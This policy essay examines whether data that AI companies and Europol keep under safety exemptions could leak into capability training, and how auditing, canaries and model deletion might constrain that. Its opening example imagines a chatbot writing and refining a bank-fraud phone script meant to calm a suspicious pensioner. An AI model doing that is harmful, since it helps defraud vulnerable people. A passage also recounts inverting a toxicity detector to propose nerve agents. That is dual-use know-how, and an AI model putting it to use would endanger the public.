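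Sealed systems spare outside developers from seeing the images, but someone on the custodian's staff still has to prepare the data and investigate strange results. Limits on staff access, which the American vendor rules require, protect the children's privacy but leave more of this work to each person. If four people split 10,000 images evenly, each sees 2,500, compared with 500 if 20 people split them.

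## Can a safety exemption become a route to capability training?

Limits on who may see exempt data do not restrict what its holder may build with it. A company that keeps flagged conversations to train a filter usually also sells a chatbot, and those conversations could improve the chatbot too. Critics therefore worry that companies could use a safety exception to get around people's refusal to have their data used for capability training, which improves a general model rather than a filter that detects or blocks content.

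### One conversation, five uses

Suppose a man who has opted out of training asks a chatbot to help him pose as a bank's fraud department. Over 12 messages, he gets it to write a telephone script and then revise it to calm a suspicious pensioner. The company's software flags the conversation, and a reviewer confirms that it is fraud. The company may now use the conversation under a safety exception, which might allow use "to improve safety" or, more narrowly, "to train detection tools".

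The obvious use is to train a separate classifier. The company labels the conversation as fraud and adds it to the classifier's training examples. Both wordings permit this.

The company could also test its next chatbot, without training it, by sending it the man's messages and checking whether it writes the script. An exemption "to improve safety" covers this test, but one "to train detection tools" does not if read literally, because the test involves no training and a chatbot is not a detector. The narrower wording therefore forbids one of the uses least likely to make a model more capable.

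If the new chatbot fails the test, developers may want to teach it to refuse. They pair the man's request with a polite refusal and train the chatbot to give that answer. They can exclude his words from the training error calculation so that the chatbot learns to produce the refusal and not the script. This is safety training in the ordinary sense, but it changes the product itself, and only the broad wording of the two permits it.

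The conversation could also influence the chatbot through a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes several answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company could train the scoring model on the fraud conversation and then use it to score answers to millions of other requests. "To improve safety" permits this if the scores measure safety. Under the narrow wording, the company could argue that the scoring model is a detector and that the man's conversation never enters the chatbot's own training. That is literally true, but what the scoring model learned from the conversation still affects the chatbot.

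Finally, the company could add the conversation to its general training data. The chatbot would learn to predict every word, including the script and the man's corrections, and might get slightly better at revising drafts and persuading people. The company could justify this by saying that a model needs to understand fraud to recognise it. That is a weak but not absurd reading of "to improve safety", and outsiders would rarely get the chance to challenge it. The narrow wording forbids general training unless the chatbot is itself a detection tool. OpenAI already uses reasoning models to look for violations, so a company could plausibly claim that its main model is a detection tool.

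### Why the line is hard to draw

Developers usually build a text classifier by taking a base model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text, and training a copy of it to label content. The chatbot may have started from the same base model, but training the classifier does not improve the chatbot as long as the two copies stay separate.

But developers can move what one copy has learned into another. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues described a method called task arithmetic. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and let θ₁ be the weights after extra training on some task. The difference between them,

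τ = θ₁ − θ₀,

represents what the extra training changed. Developers can add a multiple of τ to another model with the same structure, or subtract it. Ilharco and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and then subtracted the difference from the original. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. A company could use the same arithmetic to transfer some of a classifier's training to its chatbot without copying a single conversation, although what helps a model label fraud may not help it write.

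Safety training and capability training also adjust the same weights. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same year, researchers at Anthropic found that training large models to be helpful and harmless improved the models' scores on almost all the language tests the researchers tried. Neither experiment relied on a safety exemption, but both show that a company can honestly describe training as safety work even when it also makes the product more useful.

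A detector can steer a generator, too. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a chatbot writes answer *x*, then by Bayes' rule

*p*(*x* | safe) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *p*(safe | *x*).

The last term is the detector's score, and multiplying by it makes an ordinary chatbot favour safe answers. A simpler method is to generate several answers and keep the one that scores best. If 60% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable and the detector always recognises them, choosing from four answers gives an acceptable one 97% of the time. The company can then train the chatbot on the chosen answers and stop using the detector.

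A good detector for a dangerous subject can itself be a dangerous capability, because it can also steer a system toward harmful output. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that their drug company's molecule-design software used a toxicity predictor to avoid poisons. As an experiment, they had the software reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX.

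### Europol's training power

Europol, the EU's police agency, has a longer public record of seeking data for AI than most companies, partly because journalists can request its documents. In 2020 and 2021, police in several countries gained access to messages from three encrypted phone services that criminals used. According to Solomon's *Hungry for data* (2025), Europol was supposed to pass the data between national forces but kept copies, including more than 60 million messages from the service EncroChat. By late 2020, Europol was planning to train seven models on the messages to flag suspicious conversations.

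Europol had no explicit legal power to do this. It stopped in February 2021, after the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU bodies, signalled that it would monitor the project more closely. EDPS inspectors visited that September and found that the documents Europol gave them about the models' development were all written after the work had stopped. Europol had also failed to consider important risks, including bias. Its analysts thought there was little danger of wrongly implicating anyone, and the agency never used the models in an investigation.

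Europol's *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021), an internal policy, followed in June 2021. EU lawmakers gave the agency an express power a year later. Article 33a of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022) lets Europol use personal data in research projects, including to train algorithms, on several conditions:

- The project strictly requires the data, and Europol's director has approved it after consulting the agency's data protection and fundamental rights officers.
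- Europol informs the EDPS before the project starts.
- Staff work on a temporary copy in an isolated system, and may not send the data elsewhere or use the work to make decisions about the people in it.
- Europol erases the personal data when the project ends or the storage period expires.
- It keeps a detailed record of how and why it trained the algorithm.
- Whoever supplied the data consents, and can withdraw that consent at any time.

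These conditions are stricter than most of the exemptions for companies, but they apply mainly to the data and place few limits on the finished model. The article does not require Europol to delete a model when it erases the training data or when a supplier withdraws consent. The supplier is typically a police force or a foreign government, so the people whose messages Europol uses have no say in that use.

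The power also covers much more than detection. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that Europol finished its isolated system in 2023 and had only recently completed the first tool built in it, which removes background noise from recordings. If the prototype succeeds, Europol will offer it to national police forces. Its next planned projects are detectors for deepfaked faces and AI-generated abuse images, and a model that translates a rare language. Noise removal and translation are general abilities, so Europol may already be using this power for a modest kind of capability training. Lawmakers wrote the power broadly enough to allow this, so it is not a breach.

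### What Europol wanted from message scanning

In 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring platforms to scan private messages for child abuse. *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini, 2023) reported on minutes of a meeting where Europol asked for unfiltered access to the resulting data and wanted to apply the technology to other crimes. The minutes, which Solomon also quotes, record Europol's view that "All data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement" and that "Quality data was needed to train algorithms". Techzine's *Europol sought unlimited access to data from chat services* adds that Europol wanted no limits on how it could use the data afterwards.

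This is strong evidence that an agency wanted to make wider use of data gathered for child protection, but not that Europol did so, because lawmakers have not yet agreed on the permanent scanning law. The temporary rule lets platforms store what they find only for listed purposes, which do not include training.

The claim that all data is useful is also doubtful for training. German federal police told Solomon that 48.3% of the 205,728 reports they received from NCMEC in 2024 had no investigative value. Some of those reports may still have contained abuse images, but a developer who trained on them without checking them individually would give the classifier many wrong labels.

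By the summer of 2023, Europol's main AI project was its own classifier for abuse images, which it planned to train mostly on material from NCMEC. It later put the plan aside. In emails that Solomon obtained, Europol asked Thorn, which makes a competing classifier, for help accessing confidential technical material. Europol says it has never considered using a Thorn model.

That account is hard to check. In a case before the European Ombudsman, journalists had requested six documents about Europol's exchanges with the Commission on online child abuse and the scanning law. Europol released parts of two and refused the other four. It has also withheld or heavily redacted much of its correspondence with Thorn.

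### Can anyone supervise the agency?

The EDPS's *Request for information regarding the implementation of Article 33a* (2024) asked Europol in October 2024 how it was applying its new research power. In July 2025, the EDPS inspected Europol on other subjects, including data from private companies. According to the *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026), inspectors found too little documentation of whether abuse material from private parties fell within Europol's mandate, and unclear storage periods for some company data. They made 29 recommendations. The inspection did not find that Europol had trained anything on this material. But if Europol cannot show why it holds a file, an auditor will struggle to establish whether Europol may train on it.

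Former officials have made more serious allegations. Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it* describes an intelligence tool nicknamed the "Pressure Cooker", which insiders said let analysts bypass EU law. Europol denied hiding anything and said it had reported its systems to the EDPS transparently. The sources are anonymous, though the journalists verified the identity of the one they quote, and the allegations concern data analysis more than AI training. They matter here because isolating a training system gives little protection if analysts can copy the same data to another system that the supervisor has never seen.

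The EDPS also has few ways to punish a breach. Its head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said in Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over Shadow IT* that he can admonish Europol or order it to stop using data, with nothing in between. He thought such an order "might be really dangerous for security in Europe", so he would probably hesitate to issue one over a single improperly trained model.

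In June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing Europol's legal framework (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The proposal includes a shared space for police data and a new technology and innovation hub, according to a European Parliament summary. Statewatch warns in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that Europol could collect data on people with no link to an investigation to decide whether the data was relevant. The EDPS has called for robust safeguards and real oversight, according to Eunews' *Europol* (2026).

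EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* objects that Europol could begin sensitive work without the EDPS's approval in urgent cases or if the EDPS took more than two months to reply. But the 2022 regulation already lets Europol start early in urgent cases, or once the deadline for the EDPS's advice has passed. EDRi also objects to a bigger change, in which Europol's internal data protection officer would take over a role that now belongs to the EDPS when Europol departs from its own rules.

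### LAION and the research exception

Germany's copyright exception for research, like a safety exemption, raises the question of whether companies can benefit from a permission meant for someone else. LAION, a German non-profit, used automated tools to build LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image links with captions, and published it for free in 2022. Stability AI, which had helped fund the dataset, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

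The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. The picture came from a stock-photo site whose terms prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION. German law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining, and the court held that assembling a dataset counts as research if people can later use it to gain knowledge. The court found that LAION's purpose was not commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies also used it.

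To guard against companies working through a friendly research group, the exception does not apply if a company has both decisive influence over the group and preferential access to its results. Kneschke could not show that any company had both. Since LAION gave everyone the same access, a company could pay for a dataset and use it commercially without the research group losing its exemption.

However, the exemption did not pass to the companies. The court ruled only on LAION's copy. LAION published links, so anyone who trained on the pictures had to download their own copies and needed their own legal basis for doing so.

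An appeal court in Hamburg ruled for LAION too in December 2025, but it also relied on the mining exception open to companies. The court decided that the stock site's ban, written in ordinary English, was not a valid opt-out from that exception when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021, because it was not machine-readable. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. If the Hamburg court's reasoning stands, a company could lawfully have made the same copy, so LAION would be a weaker example of a loophole than critics often suggest.

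A safety exemption would usually be harder to exploit in this way because its holder could not publish the data. But the holder could publish or sell a model trained on it, and other companies would then get much of the benefit without using the data themselves.

### A photo app's face recognition

The clearest case of data ending up in a commercial model comes from Everalbum, an American company that ran the photo-storage app Ever. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the company took millions of faces from users' photographs and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition. It used the technology in the app and sold it to businesses under the name Paravision.

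Everalbum told users that it would delete their photographs if they deactivated their accounts. The Commission alleged that, until at least October 2019, the company instead kept them indefinitely, and that it misled many users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures. In a 2021 settlement that included no fine, the company agreed to delete the photographs of users who had left, as well as any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

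The case shows how easily a company can find a second use for data it already holds when the new product is valuable and users cannot see the training. It did not involve a safety exemption. The Commission also treated the retention and the face recognition as separate deceptions, so the case does not show how many former users' pictures were in the training data.

### No documented case at an AI laboratory

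There is no publicly documented case of an AI laboratory using data held under a safety exemption to train a more capable general model. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it has not happened, because laboratories keep their training records secret. Some exceptions are also so broad that such training might not be a breach, so a former employee who saw flagged conversations in a general training set could not easily tell whether the company had broken its commitments.

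The closest precedent at a large technology company is Twitter's use of security information for advertising. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the US government accused it of asking users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then using them to target advertisements. More than 140 million people had provided this information, and Twitter used it this way even though it already had plenty of other data. Laboratories might be more careful, but Twitter's conduct makes it unreasonable to dismiss the concern as hypothetical.

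### Would companies gain much?

Defenders of exemptions reply that exempt datasets are too small to make a general model noticeably more capable. This is almost certainly true of abuse images. The Polish hotline's collection had 7,688 images, or one for every 760,000 entries in LAION-5B. Companies also have a strong reason not to train a general model on such images, since doing so could make it better at producing illegal pictures.

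The reply is much weaker for conversations, because flagged ones would add little to a model's general knowledge. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and its software flags 0.05% of them, the share of requests that Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers flagged. The company would collect about 18 million flagged conversations a year. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total 18 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024.

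But companies use far less data in the later stages of training, when they teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Meta used just over 10 million human-annotated examples at this stage for Llama 3, along with public datasets. If one in five flagged conversations came from people who had opted out, the exception alone would give the company about 3.6 million more conversations a year. Most would be too short, repetitive or unpleasant to be useful, but even a small fraction could matter.

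The usefulness of flagged data for training also differs by subject. A thousand requests for fake bank messages would teach a general model almost nothing new. But a cyber filter could easily flag a long session in which a security engineer directs an AI agent to find and fix a flaw in a company's network, and that session is a worked example of a skill that laboratories compete on. The risk of capability training is therefore probably greatest in cybersecurity, where the same session can contain both an attack and valuable professional work.

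A company would still have reasons to hold back. It already has conversations from people who allow training, and it can pay specialists to write more. It would risk fines, lawsuits and the trust of business customers for data it could often replace. That makes a secret programme to harvest flagged conversations unlikely. Gradual drift seems more plausible. One team might train a scoring model for safety, and another might later find that the model's scores also improve the product.

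### The cost of refusing exemptions

The other common reply is that refusing exemptions also harms people, such as children whose pictures an untested detector misses. For abuse images, this is a strong argument for allowing tests, which need real examples, and a somewhat weaker argument for allowing training.

Fraud also has victims, but the company in the example could catch the man's next attempt while keeping his conversation out of its general training data. Developers can also replace some conversations with synthetic ones, as Anthropic did for its weapons classifiers, so a narrower exception would have smaller drawbacks here than for abuse images.

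A very narrow exception could still hurt people. If the company is not allowed to use the man's messages to test its next chatbot or train it to refuse, that chatbot may write the same script for someone else. Separate filters might catch the script, but they also make mistakes. The best argument for broader wording is that it allows testing and refusal training, but lawmakers or companies could explicitly permit both without allowing general training.

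### Naming the models, not the motive

An exemption for work done "to improve safety" depends on the company's motive, and a claimed motive is hard to disprove. An exemption that listed the permitted uses would be easier to enforce. It could let a company use the data to train software that only judges content, to test any model, and to teach a general model to refuse, provided that the refusal is the only text the model learns to produce. It could prohibit using the data for any other training of a general model.

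The wording also has to cover indirect use. Anthropic's promise not to train new Claude models on the data it keeps from certain business customers clearly rules out training on the conversations themselves, but it is less clear whether it rules out training on the scores of a classifier trained on them. A strict rule would ban using those scores to train a general model, but reward signals are one of the main ways developers teach chatbots not to help criminals. A more moderate rule would allow scores that measure only safety and require the company to record what each scoring model measures, so that auditors have something specific to check.

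### Separate storage and training records

Keeping exempt data in a separate store with its own staff prevents accidental use in capability training. An engineer who gathers every available conversation for a new model cannot include flagged ones if the software has no access to them. Separation does much less to stop senior managers, who control both teams, from deciding to use the data for capability training. It also does not stop the safety team from giving the capability team a finished scoring model.

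An auditor could use hashes to check for direct copying. The company would record a hash of every document in each training run, and the auditor would compare these with hashes of the exempt data without reading any of the documents. The auditor would also need to look for near-copies, which exact hashes miss. Europol must keep its training record and show it to interested parties on request, but the detailed logs are kept for only two years after a project ends. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary that mentions user conversations would not reveal whether they included flagged ones.

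An auditor could also plant invented conversations, known as canaries, in the exempt store. Each would contain a random number, and the auditor would later test whether the general model finds that number unusually likely. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure for this, called exposure:

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*,

where *N* is the number of possible values and *r* is the planted number's rank when the model orders them from most to least likely. If the planted number has nine digits and ranks first among a billion possibilities, its exposure is about 30. The chance of this happening with a model that never saw the number is one in a billion.

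Because the auditor chooses the number at random, the risk of a false accusation is known in advance, unlike in ordinary membership inference. But a clean result is only weak evidence that the restricted data did not contribute to a model's training. The model may not memorise a number that appeared once in its training data, staff might recognise the canaries and remove them, and a model trained only on a classifier's scores would never have been exposed to the number.

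### Deleting the model

A company that is fined and made to delete data can still benefit from what it did if it keeps the model trained on that data. Everalbum had to delete its models as well as the photographs. In 2022 the US government imposed a similar order on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent. The company had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data and pay $1.5 million.

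This remedy can be weaker when it comes late. Paravision said that in September 2020, months before the settlement became public, it had released a new face-recognition model that used no Ever users' data. Deleting the older models after that probably did little harm to its business, and it kept the customers and experience it had gained from them. Deletion also doesn't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An order would have to cover later models trained on the deleted model's answers, or the company could keep much of what the deleted model had learned.

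For a leading general model, deletion may be too severe a threat to be credible. If a few thousand exempt conversations entered the training data of a system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a regulator might hesitate to destroy it, much as Wiewiórowski hesitates to order Europol to stop using data. Software meant to remove the influence of particular examples from a model would be cheaper, but it is difficult to prove that the removal worked.

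Companies could make deletion more practical by using exempt data only at the end of training and saving a copy of the model just before that. They could also put everything learned from the data into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can remove. A regulator could then order the company to return to the earlier copy or delete the adapter. This would work for refusal training, which usually comes late. A company that had secretly mixed exempt conversations into its general training data would have no clean copy to return to, and would have to retrain from an earlier stage or start again.
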